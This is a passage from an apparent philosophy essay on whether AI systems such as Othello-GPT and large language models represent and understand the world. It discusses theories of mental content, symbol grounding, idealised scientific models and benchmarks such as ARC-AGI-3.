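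The second case is Othello-GPT. Suppose it encodes one disc as belonging to the wrong player, in a position where this doesn't affect which moves are legal next. Is the network wrong about the board, or is its state only about the next legal moves, and therefore correct?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein apply several theories of content to language models. The first, from Dretske, starts with the idea that a state can carry information, as smoke carries information about fire. On Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that something is so if, under suitable background conditions, the probability that it is so, given the state, is 1.

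For Mark's robots, green carries the information that a square holds 2 to 8 cans. During their evolution it also carried the information that the square was worth at least three points. The definition assigns both contents to green and gives no way to choose between them. It also doesn't allow green to misrepresent a square. If a fault made a square with nine cans look green, we would have to say that green did not carry the information that a square holds 2 to 8 cans.

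Dretske's solution was to fix a state's content by the information it carried while the creature was learning. After that, the state can occur even when its content is false. If we treat the robots' evolution as their learning period, then on the square with five cans, one of green's two contents is true and the other is false.

Othello-GPT's internal board doesn't quite meet the strict definition, because even the best linear probes misread a few squares in a thousand. It does meet a weaker definition, which requires only that a state raise the probability of what it represents. If the encoding acquired its content in training, then it would be misrepresenting the board whenever it encoded the wrong disc.

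A system may not use all the information that can be decoded from it, so Goldstein and Levinstein also require, following Fodor, that a representation help cause what the system does. The edits to Othello-GPT's internal board show that the board meets this requirement.

### Fly, dark spot or food

A frog snaps at any small, dark object that moves past it, edible or not. Here are three things the frog's percept might represent, with the cases in which each representation would be true.

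| What moves past | "There is a fly" | "There is a small dark moving thing" | "There is food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edible fly | True | True | True |
| An edible beetle | False | True | True |
| A poisonous fly | True | True | False |
| A lead pellet | False | True | False |

Ruth Millikan explains what a state represents by the evolutionary history of the mechanisms that use it. Natural selection favoured those mechanisms for doing something, and the state represents whatever condition must hold for them to do it. This explains error, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as a diseased heart does. The frog's percept guides its tongue, and snapping helped its ancestors only when it brought them food. On Millikan's view, the percept therefore means food and is false when a pellet triggers it.

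Karen Neander also appeals to natural selection but reaches a different answer. She discusses toads, whose visual systems contain states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. On her view, these states have the function of responding to such objects, so they represent something small, dark and moving. If the same is true of the frog, it sees the pellet correctly, even though its response is useless.

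Evolutionary history alone doesn't settle this disagreement. Where the frog evolved, small dark moving things were usually flies and usually food, so selection for snapping at any one of these also selected for snapping at the other two. Cohen made the same point about dragonflies that lay their eggs on shiny tombstones.

It is hardest to determine what a percept represents when it is an interface percept, which sorts things by their usefulness to the creature. The creature can detect usefulness only through some feature that goes with it, so the percept could represent either the feature or the usefulness. If the creature does only one thing with the percept, its behaviour fits both interpretations.

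A richer encoding leaves fewer candidates for what a percept represents. If, as Anderson argued, an animal's percept of saltiness keeps rising with the amount of salt while the value of salt peaks at a moderate amount, the percept can't simply represent value. The candidates narrow further if the animal uses the same percept both to look for salt and to avoid it. The conditions that made the agents in Berke's simulation preserve the order of quantities would therefore also make it easier to say what their percepts are about.

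Mark's robots raise the same problem as the frog. The genes for colouring spread because they led robots to squares worth taking. On Millikan's view, green means "worth taking", so once five cans earn nothing, the robot is wrong about the square with five cans. On Neander's view, green means "2 to 8 cans", so the robot is still right.

Othello-GPT did not evolve by natural selection, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough. Training changes weights in a chosen direction, while mutations are random, but they think this doesn't matter because both processes provide a standard for success and failure. If so, the internal board persisted through training because matching the discs on the real board improved predictions. Representing a disc incorrectly is then an error even when it doesn't make the prediction worse.

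Historical theories have the strange consequence that if a file of random numbers happened to equal Othello-GPT's weights, it would make the same predictions but represent nothing, because no training had produced it. Dretske accepted a similar conclusion about an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by chance. He thought most machines lacked the right history too, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his account apparently allows a machine to acquire one by learning.

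### Maps that a system uses

A road map represents a region partly because distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground. Robert Cummins, Nicholas Shea and Paweł Gładziejewski have each developed a structural theory that extends this idea to internal states.

Two colours have very little structure. The only relation between red and green is that they differ, and the same is true of wet and dry or day and night. On a purely structural theory, the robot's colours represent almost nothing and so can hardly be wrong.

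Othello-GPT's encoding has 64 squares whose contents change together as discs flip. It matches the board well, but it fits the board turned 180 degrees equally well, because half a turn leaves the rules and the starting position unchanged. Goldstein and Levinstein point out more generally that several different things can share one structure, so resemblance alone cannot determine which of them an internal state refers to.

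Shea therefore counts a resemblance as representation only if the system uses it to perform its function. Othello-GPT's later layers use the encoding to predict the symbols for particular squares, so the encoding doesn't represent the turned board.

Cummins distinguishes what a representation depicts from what someone applies it to. A map of Paris may be accurate, but using it to get around London is a mistake. Similarly, an internal board with one wrong disc may accurately depict some other position, and the error is in applying it to the current game. Gładziejewski adds that a system should be able to detect such errors. Othello-GPT's internal state tends to jump further after an illegal move than after a legal one, but nobody has shown that the network uses the jump to correct anything.

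### Interpreters and scorekeepers

Searle distinguishes the original intentionality of minds from the derived intentionality of sentences, which mean something only because people interpret them. Daniel Dennett thinks all intentionality is derived, including our own. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them is a good way to predict its behaviour, and it misrepresents the world when the best interpretation of its behaviour is that it believes something false.

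Saying that the robot stops at green squares predicts its behavior as well as saying that it wants points and believes green squares contain them. When five cans stop earning points, we could say either that the robot has a false belief about points or that it wants five cans, and Dennett would say that no further fact settles which is right.

Othello-GPT is a better candidate for having beliefs. We can predict its moves, even in positions that never came up in training, by assuming that it knows where the discs are. It is harder to say what it wants, since it learned from random games and doesn't try to win. If it represented a disc incorrectly, the error would count as a false belief only if it affected some later prediction.

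Searle objected that this approach would give beliefs to thermostats. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that some conditions for representation come in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum may meet them slightly. They think it is still an open question whether language models have beliefs and desires, partly because a small change in a prompt's wording can change what the models do.

In Robert Brandom's theory, to assert something is to take on a commitment that other people can challenge, and speakers keep score of what each of them is committed and entitled to. A sentence gets its content from its role in this practice of giving and asking for reasons. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that when people talk to language models, only the people keep score. He calls a world model "a representation without a practice" and thinks that making it more detailed brings it no closer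 to meaning.

Neither the robot nor Othello-GPT takes part in such a practice, so on this view neither can make a mistake of its own. The wrong disc is an error only by the standards of a researcher who compares it with the board. Fenoglio explains chatbots' false statements in the same way. In his account, the model made no commitment to truth, and the failure arises when people judge its output as if it had. He thinks greater capability would not change this, but he leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the necessary standing.

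This is a plausible account of what it takes to assert something. It works less well as an account of all representation, because frogs represent things without giving reasons. Fenoglio also objects that designers decide what a world model should treat as relevant, but a frog doesn't choose what is relevant to it either, since natural selection determined that. Even if nobody assesses it, an error in Othello-GPT's internal board would lead the network to predict illegal moves in many positions.

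### The octopus on the cable

Text-only language models have a less direct connection with the world than Othello-GPT has with its board. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which replies usually follow which messages, until it can pass for one of the islanders. Then the other islander invents a catapult. Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail to discuss it convincingly, because it has never connected the islanders' words with the objects needed to build one.

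Their argument assumes that meaning requires a connection between words and things outside language, and that text alone cannot provide this connection. Goldstein and Levinstein mainly dispute the second premise. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing causes states in a language model, so a causal chain connects cats to the model. They also point out that a representation need not be caused by what it represents. For example, a fall in air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the coming storm, and the reading represents the storm without being caused by it.

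They add that a sufficiently clever octopus could form hypotheses about what was producing the messages, as scientists do about particles too small to see. As evidence, they cite the small transformers of Shai and colleagues, which encoded beliefs about a hidden process from the symbols it produced. But each of those networks had plenty of data from a single simple process, whereas the octopus has only a few messages about a new device.

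Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on whether the octopus represents the catapult, but they are more confident about language models. Probes find information in these models, and edits show that some of it affects their output. The models' encodings of colours also partly match the relations between colours. Training selects for whatever improves prediction, which may include tracking the world. This evidence shows that the models represent the world only if meeting these conditions is enough for representation and the same states meet them all. For colours, the evidence comes only from decoding.

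### Whether human raters can supply the connection

The psychologist Stevan Harnad posed a similar problem for symbolic AI in 1990. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters. The symbol grounding problem, as Harnad called it, is how symbols could get their meaning from something other than symbols.

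Neural networks compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, rather than dictionary entries. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the grounding problem returns in a new form. They find five ideas of grounding in the literature, including sensorimotor grounding, which links words to perception and action, and relational grounding, which links words to one another. They think the problem is about referential grounding, which connects a state to the thing it stands for.

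*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) treats the relation between referential and relational grounding as the most important part of this debate. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that shows how the two could work together. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, a text-only model, grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples that named the direction of the 1. When the examples covered only northerly and easterly directions, the model could still name southerly and westerly ones. It also adapted when they rotated the grids so that the words no longer matched their usual directions.

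GPT-3 had evidently learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and a few examples were enough for it to map them all onto a grid. But the rotated grids show that these relations fit several orientations equally well, just as Othello-GPT's encoding fits a board after half a turn, so something else has to determine which orientation applies.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a system's history can make its internal states about the world, as in the theories of Dretske and Millikan. They focus on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. If a rater checks an atlas before preferring one answer to another, facts about the world help determine which internal states training strengthens. Those states can then acquire the function of tracking these facts. On this account, a text-only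 model may have grounded states, and giving a model images or a body does not guarantee them.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow for grounding without human feedback in limited domains. Othello seems a good example of one, because the rules determine whether a predicted move is legal.

Their answer requires two premises: that the right causal history is enough to give a state content, and that human ratings provide this history. The second premise has the same problem as the frog example. A rater who shares the common but mistaken belief that Reno is east of San Diego, and doesn't check, will reward the wrong answer. The function of the model's state could therefore be to track where Reno is or to track what raters will approve of. The two usually go together, as flies and dark spots do. The first reading is more plausible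 if raters check their facts, and the second if they go by confidence or style.

### Solving the problem or avoiding it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the grounding problem rather than solve it, by using the connections people have already made between words and things. In their formal framework, a person can learn about the world by experience or by reading. A model has no counterpart to experience, and its output becomes a claim about the world only when a user interprets it.

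They define hallucination within the same framework. Let *P*₁ be the set of claims an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources in a given situation, and *P*₂ the set of claims a user would take from the model's output. The model hallucinates if *P*₂ contains anything not in *P*₁. By this definition, a lucky guess that no reliable source supports is a hallucination even if it is true. If every reliable source placed Reno east of San Diego, a model that repeated this would be wrong but not hallucinating. The definition therefore measures a model's errors against human knowledge and not directly against the world.

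The claim that models only circumvent the grounding problem assumes that grounding requires unmediated access to the world. But most people know about Mars only through other people's words and pictures, and their beliefs are still about Mars. Floridi and colleagues could reply that these people have experienced rocks, deserts and the night sky, and that this experience supports what they read. The assumption would then be that a system needs some direct experience before it can rely on other people's. No such experience is needed on Goldstein and Levinstein's account if a long causal chain is enough, or on Coelho Mollo and Millière's if the right history is enough.

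It is easier to agree that a model's sentences are about the world than that its internal states are. Kim describes the philosopher Emma Borg's (2025) view that language models' outputs have real meaning because they defer to a practice that is already meaningful, though the models lack original intentionality. On this view, a model's sentence that uses the name "Reno" is about Reno because of how English speakers use the name. The sentence's meaning does not settle whether anything inside the model is also about Reno.

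Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that grounding would amount to understanding, so *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what we would gain by establishing that models are grounded. One answer is a standard by which the model itself can be wrong. For example, a model that places Reno too far east has misrepresented the city's location if one of its internal states is about Reno. Otherwise, it has only produced a sentence that is false by our standards.

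## Whether a simplified model can amount to understanding

A model's internal state can correctly represent where Reno is even if the model understands nothing about Reno. Understanding usually involves seeing how things depend on one another. Someone who understands why Reno is dry, for example, knows that the mountains to its west block most of the rain, and that the city would be wetter without them.

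One common reason for doubting that AI systems understand anything is that their internal models leave out so much, as in Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG. But human perception leaves out a great deal too. This suggests a reply, which we can call the parity argument:

1. Human perception gives us a simplified model of our surroundings.
2. People understand some things about the world by perceiving it.
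3. So having only a simplified model of something does not rule out understanding it.
4. Trained AI systems also have simplified models of the things they deal with.
5. So the simplicity of those models does not, by itself, rule out understanding.

Step 2 is the easiest to dispute. Hoffman thinks that evolution tuned our perceptions to fitness payoffs and that they match none of the world's structure. If he is right, perception might teach us to use an interface without giving us any understanding of what lies behind it. But people would then be no better off than machines, so the objection would still fail.

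The argument shows that simplifying a model doesn't rule out understanding, but it doesn't show that AI systems understand the world. Some simplifications make understanding harder. For example, the photocopied floor plan in Chiang's essay was simpler than the original, but it would mislead anyone choosing between the rooms.

### What the ideal gas law leaves out

Philosophers of science have thought hard about how a simplified model can help, because scientists use so many of them. A standard example is the ideal gas law,

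*pV* = *nRT*,

where *p* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas, *T* its temperature above absolute zero, and *R* a constant. Suppose a sealed steel container of gas warms from 20 °C to 60 °C, or from 293 to 333 kelvin. Its volume and the amount of gas stay the same, so the pressure rises by a factor of 333/293, or about 14%. The law treats gas molecules as points that exert no forces on one another. No real gas is like this, and the law breaks down at high pressures and low temperatures.

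Physicists have a more accurate alternative to the ideal gas law, the virial equation, which can include any number of correction terms for the forces between molecules. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) argues that they still use the simpler law because too much information can hide a pattern. If we get nearly the right pressure while ignoring the forces, we learn that the forces hardly matter here. Someone who calculated every force might get a slightly better figure without noticing this. Similarly, physicists can treat water dripping from a tap as a vertical line and ignore gravity at the moment a drop breaks off. This shows why drops of quite different liquids have the same shape at that moment.

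But a model needs more than simplicity to amount to understanding. According to Elgin's *Models in Scientific Understanding*, a person understands a topic only if their view of it is grounded in fact, responds to evidence, and supports nontrivial inferences. A review of her book *True Enough* says she calls the connection to the facts a "tether".

In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik gives three conditions for understanding. The person must grasp a causal pattern, including where it stops holding; the thing they want to understand must follow that pattern; and the pattern must be the one they are asking about. The gas law helps explain the pressure in a can of hairspray that heats up in a parked car, but someone who wants to know why the car got so hot needs the greenhouse effect. Whether a false assumption is useful also depends on the question. Biologists who study natural selection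 often assume an infinite population to remove the effects of chance on which genes spread, but this assumption would be useless for studying those effects.

A model of the kind MuZero learns can fail Potochnik's second condition. The earlier model that always predicted the red room gave the door its correct value, which is enough for an agent that only has to score points. But it gives no understanding of where the door leads, because the door doesn't always lead to the red room.

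Philosophers disagree about whether a simplified model's false assumptions are part of the understanding or only help people to reach it. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, describe the ideal gas law as a central case in this debate. According to Potochnik's *Abandoning Veritism*, both sides agree that idealisations are valuable and that understanding still requires some accuracy. The parity argument doesn't depend on who is right, since both sides accept that people understand gases with the help of a simplified model.

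The ideal gas law is an imperfect parallel for perception. Physicists know that it treats molecules as points when they are not, and they can predict when this will make the law inaccurate. Most perceivers don't know what their senses leave out, and nobody has shown that MuZero detects what its model omits.

### What would count as understanding in a machine

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target. The question "Does AI understand language?" leaves both unclear. The system might be a type of network, one trained model, that model with internet access, or the model together with the person prompting it. The target might be grammar or the meanings of words.

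They compare two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances. EQUATION calculates *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Like the gas law, this formula is an idealisation, because it ignores air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

On an ability-based account, understanding is a matter of what a system can do. LOOK-UP would understand falling objects better if this test were the only measure. But if its table covers only whole seconds, it can't give the distance fallen after 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. On a model-based account, understanding depends on what is inside the system. EQUATION understands better on this account even where the two give identical answers, because it represents how distance depends on time.

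Both kinds of account have difficulties. A person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation might still constantly misapply it, and we would hesitate to say that they understood it. Good performance can also mislead, especially if developers have tuned a system to the test.

Either account can add a requirement about history, as some theories of content do. An AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, might have ended up in exactly the same state by talking to a different, very similar Alex. If we think it understands only the Alex it has met, then history matters. Either account might also require experience, since it may be impossible to understand grief fully without having felt it. Chen and colleagues don't choose between these options, but they point out that people who don't say which one they mean will talk past one another, even if they agree on all the evidence.

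Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for evidence inside networks. They distinguish three kinds of understanding:

- *Conceptual* understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers amplified it, the model named the bridge as the most calorific food at McDonald's.
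- *State-of-the-world* understanding connects concepts to form facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can keep track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
- *Principled* understanding replaces a collection of facts with the rule behind them.

Their main example of principled understanding is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers "modulo 113", which means counting starts again from 0 after 112, as a clock starts again after 12. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which becomes 126 − 113 = 13. The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got those right but failed on the rest, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

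Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle with 113 steps. To add 55 and 71, it combines a turn of 55 steps with a turn of 71, which ends at step 13. It then scores every possible answer *c* by how close it is to that point, using

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where *k* is the number of times the numbers wrap around the circle. A single value of *k* works badly because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The network combines five values, but two are enough to show why this helps.

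| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The network made this change only when training penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions. By switching off the circular calculation and the memorised answers separately, researchers found that the calculation developed first and that training then removed most of the memorised answers. In this case, losing detail helped the network handle new examples. The network resembles EQUATION more than LOOK-UP, although its target is a single operation.

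Large language models are messier. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses one process that estimates the total at about 92 and others that work out the last digit, and together they give 95. Beckmann and Queloz call such combinations parallel mechanisms. They suggest that people need a few simple principles because human working memory is small, and that a machine might understand through many separate rules of thumb.

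Whether that is plausible depends partly on a disagreement between Potochnik and Elgin. Potochnik thinks simple patterns are valuable because human minds are limited and the world is complicated. If that is right, a machine with a much larger memory might need them less. Elgin thinks even an omniscient God would do well to use idealised models. On her view, a thousand accurate rules of thumb could still leave out what their cases have in common. Her view seems stronger where a system has to deal with new cases, since separate rules that cover every familiar case may not cover them.

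### Tracking states and knowing why

Gupta and Pruthi argue that even an accurate world model may fall short of human understanding. They use Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, you line up 641 dominoes and tip the first one. A particular row of dominoes falls if the machine finds a divisor, and for 641 that row stays standing.

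A model that tracked every domino could be used to explain why the domino stays standing: no neighbouring domino fell, none of the neighbours' neighbours fell, and so on. This is true, but the illuminating explanation is that 641 is prime, which is not a property of any domino.

Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about mathematical proofs. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Their third example is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Someone could picture the jumps perfectly without knowing that Bohr introduced them to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

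One reply is that a world model could include abstract states such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if a world model can include any abstraction, no failure of understanding could count against the theory that understanding consists in having one. This is a good objection to the general theory, but researchers can still test whether a particular network represents primality, as they did for Othello-GPT's discs. They could change the supposed state from "prime" to "not prime" and see whether the network now predicts that the row will fall.

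The example of Bohr's atom also combines two things a student might understand: hydrogen and Bohr's theory. A student may be able to use the model to work out which frequencies hydrogen gives off without knowing why Bohr proposed it. That student understands something about hydrogen but doesn't understand the theory as an answer to a problem. Gupta and Pruthi don't claim that AI systems are incapable of either kind of understanding.

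### Using a map and making one

Wu (2026) argues in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that even if a system has and uses an accurate model with the right abstractions, this doesn't show whether the system could produce such a model for itself.

In Wu's example, two systems have the same correct map of six locations joined by passages, and they use the same procedure to search it. Suppose the passages form a corridor, A–B–C–D–E–F. The six locations make 15 pairs, and for each pair we can ask whether a passage joins them, whether you can get from one to the other, and what the shortest route is. The two systems give the same correct answers to all 45 questions, and they work the answers out from the map rather than looking up stored answers.

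Now both systems receive 15 reports about a different building whose six locations have the same names. Each report states whether a passage joins one pair of locations. In this building, D has a passage to each of the other five locations, and there are no other passages. One system records the reports in a new map and gives the shortest route from A to F as A–D–F. The other keeps its old map and still answers A–B–C–D–E–F.

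Both systems had all the information they needed. Neither the 45 questions about the first building nor harder questions about it could have revealed the difference between them. We have to test a system in a new place to find out whether it can make maps.

Making a map can mean several things. A system might be able to use a rule it is given but not work out the same rule from examples. It might learn from well-chosen examples but choose useless ones for itself. Wu describes five gaps of this kind. In one imagined case, two learners have to discover which combinations of four features put a device in a category. There are 16 combinations, and each learner may ask 16 questions. One asks about every combination, while the other asks about the same one 16 times and learns almost nothing.

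| What a system has shown it can do | What this leaves open |
|---|---|
| Recognise something in different forms | Whether it can learn to recognise something new |
| Apply a map or rule, including to new questions | Whether it could have worked out the map or rule |
| Learn a rule from a full description | Whether it can learn one from examples |
| Learn from the examples it receives | Whether it can choose informative ones |
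| Remember what it learned for a certain time | Whether it can remember for longer or build on it |

Othello-GPT belongs in the second row. The training process produced a representation of the board from lists of moves, but the experiments don't show whether the finished network could learn another game from examples. It might, since a network whose weights no longer change can sometimes learn from examples in its input.

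In Wu's view, one can understand something without having devised the simplified model of it oneself. Most people learned about prime numbers from a teacher and still understand them. The distinction between understanding a model and being able to devise one matters when someone hears that a network "understands Othello" and expects it to learn games as a clever child would.

### Famous proofs and unfamiliar games

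Present AI systems are extremely uneven in ability. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation, open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Yet leading models still count objects in pictures poorly, as their scores on HumanSightBench showed.

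If understanding is always understanding of a particular thing, these results don't conflict. A model can understand a lot about computation and little about how many keys are on a ring. Its image encoder may also have lost the number of keys before the rest of the model could use it, in which case the mistake doesn't show whether the model understands numbers.

The proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean, which confirms that every step follows. Poincaré thought most people want more than this. But the models also had to find the proofs, which they probably couldn't have done without some way of telling promising steps from useless ones. On an ability-based account, finding them is strong evidence of mathematical understanding. Gupta and Pruthi would also ask whether a model can pick out the key idea, explain why it was a natural thing to try, and outline the strategy. We can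 ask a model these questions, but a good answer could come from similar explanations in its training data.

A proof is also a poor test of whether a system can learn how an unfamiliar place works. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test this. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Without being told the rules or the goal, the player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game different from existing games and from the others in the set.

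The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random earns little. According to *Explore Before You Solve* (2026), the penalty for extra actions is quadratic. If the credit for a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to the system's actions, a system that needs twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A system could therefore solve every game and still score only 70% if it used about a fifth more actions than people need.

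People can solve every game in ARC Prize's test. In March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these ARC Prize results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

Chen and colleagues would attribute the two scores to two different systems, one combining the model with the adapted setup and the other combining it with the standard setup. On an ability-based account, both scores are good evidence that these systems can understand new games of this kind. On a model-based account, they are only indirect evidence, because scoring a system doesn't require looking inside it. If the right history matters, ARC-AGI-3 is a better test than most, since the player learns about each game by acting in it rather than from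 other people's descriptions.

Wu's distinctions give these results more weight than Othello-GPT's. In the original ARC test, the player got examples and had to find the rule behind them. In ARC-AGI-3, the player also has to decide what to try, an ability the learner with 16 identical questions lacked. It must also carry what it learns from one level to the next, though a high score doesn't show that it would remember a game the following week. Wu would credit the whole system with these abilities, and the gap of almost 30 points between the setups is a good reason not to credit the model alone.

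The games also test whether a player can work out an unstated goal, which takes more than tracking states. A player could predict the effect of every key and still not know the goal. A player who works it out has some of what Gupta and Pruthi found missing from the model of the dominoes, because the goal explains why one sequence of moves makes sense and another doesn't.

According to Wu, the published version of Beckmann and Queloz's paper distinguishes "crystallized" understanding of a principle learned in training from "fluid" understanding of one found while solving a new problem. The modular addition network has only crystallized understanding. Success at ARC-AGI-3 suggests fluid understanding, but the score doesn't show whether a system found a general rule for each game or combined enough rules of thumb to finish it.

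A model that had practised on thousands of similar games might also have much less to discover in a new one. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks this happened with its earlier tests. When it checked Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the tests' code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had not mentioned it. We would learn more from a test that changed a rule partway through a game. A system that had grasped the rule, in Potochnik's sense, should notice that it no longer held and work out which of its plans still made sense.

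Even a perfect score would be little evidence of how well a model sees, because the designers wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning rather than perception. Every cell has one of 16 distinct colours, and nothing moves until the player acts. A photograph of overlapping keys on a ring is harder to perceive.
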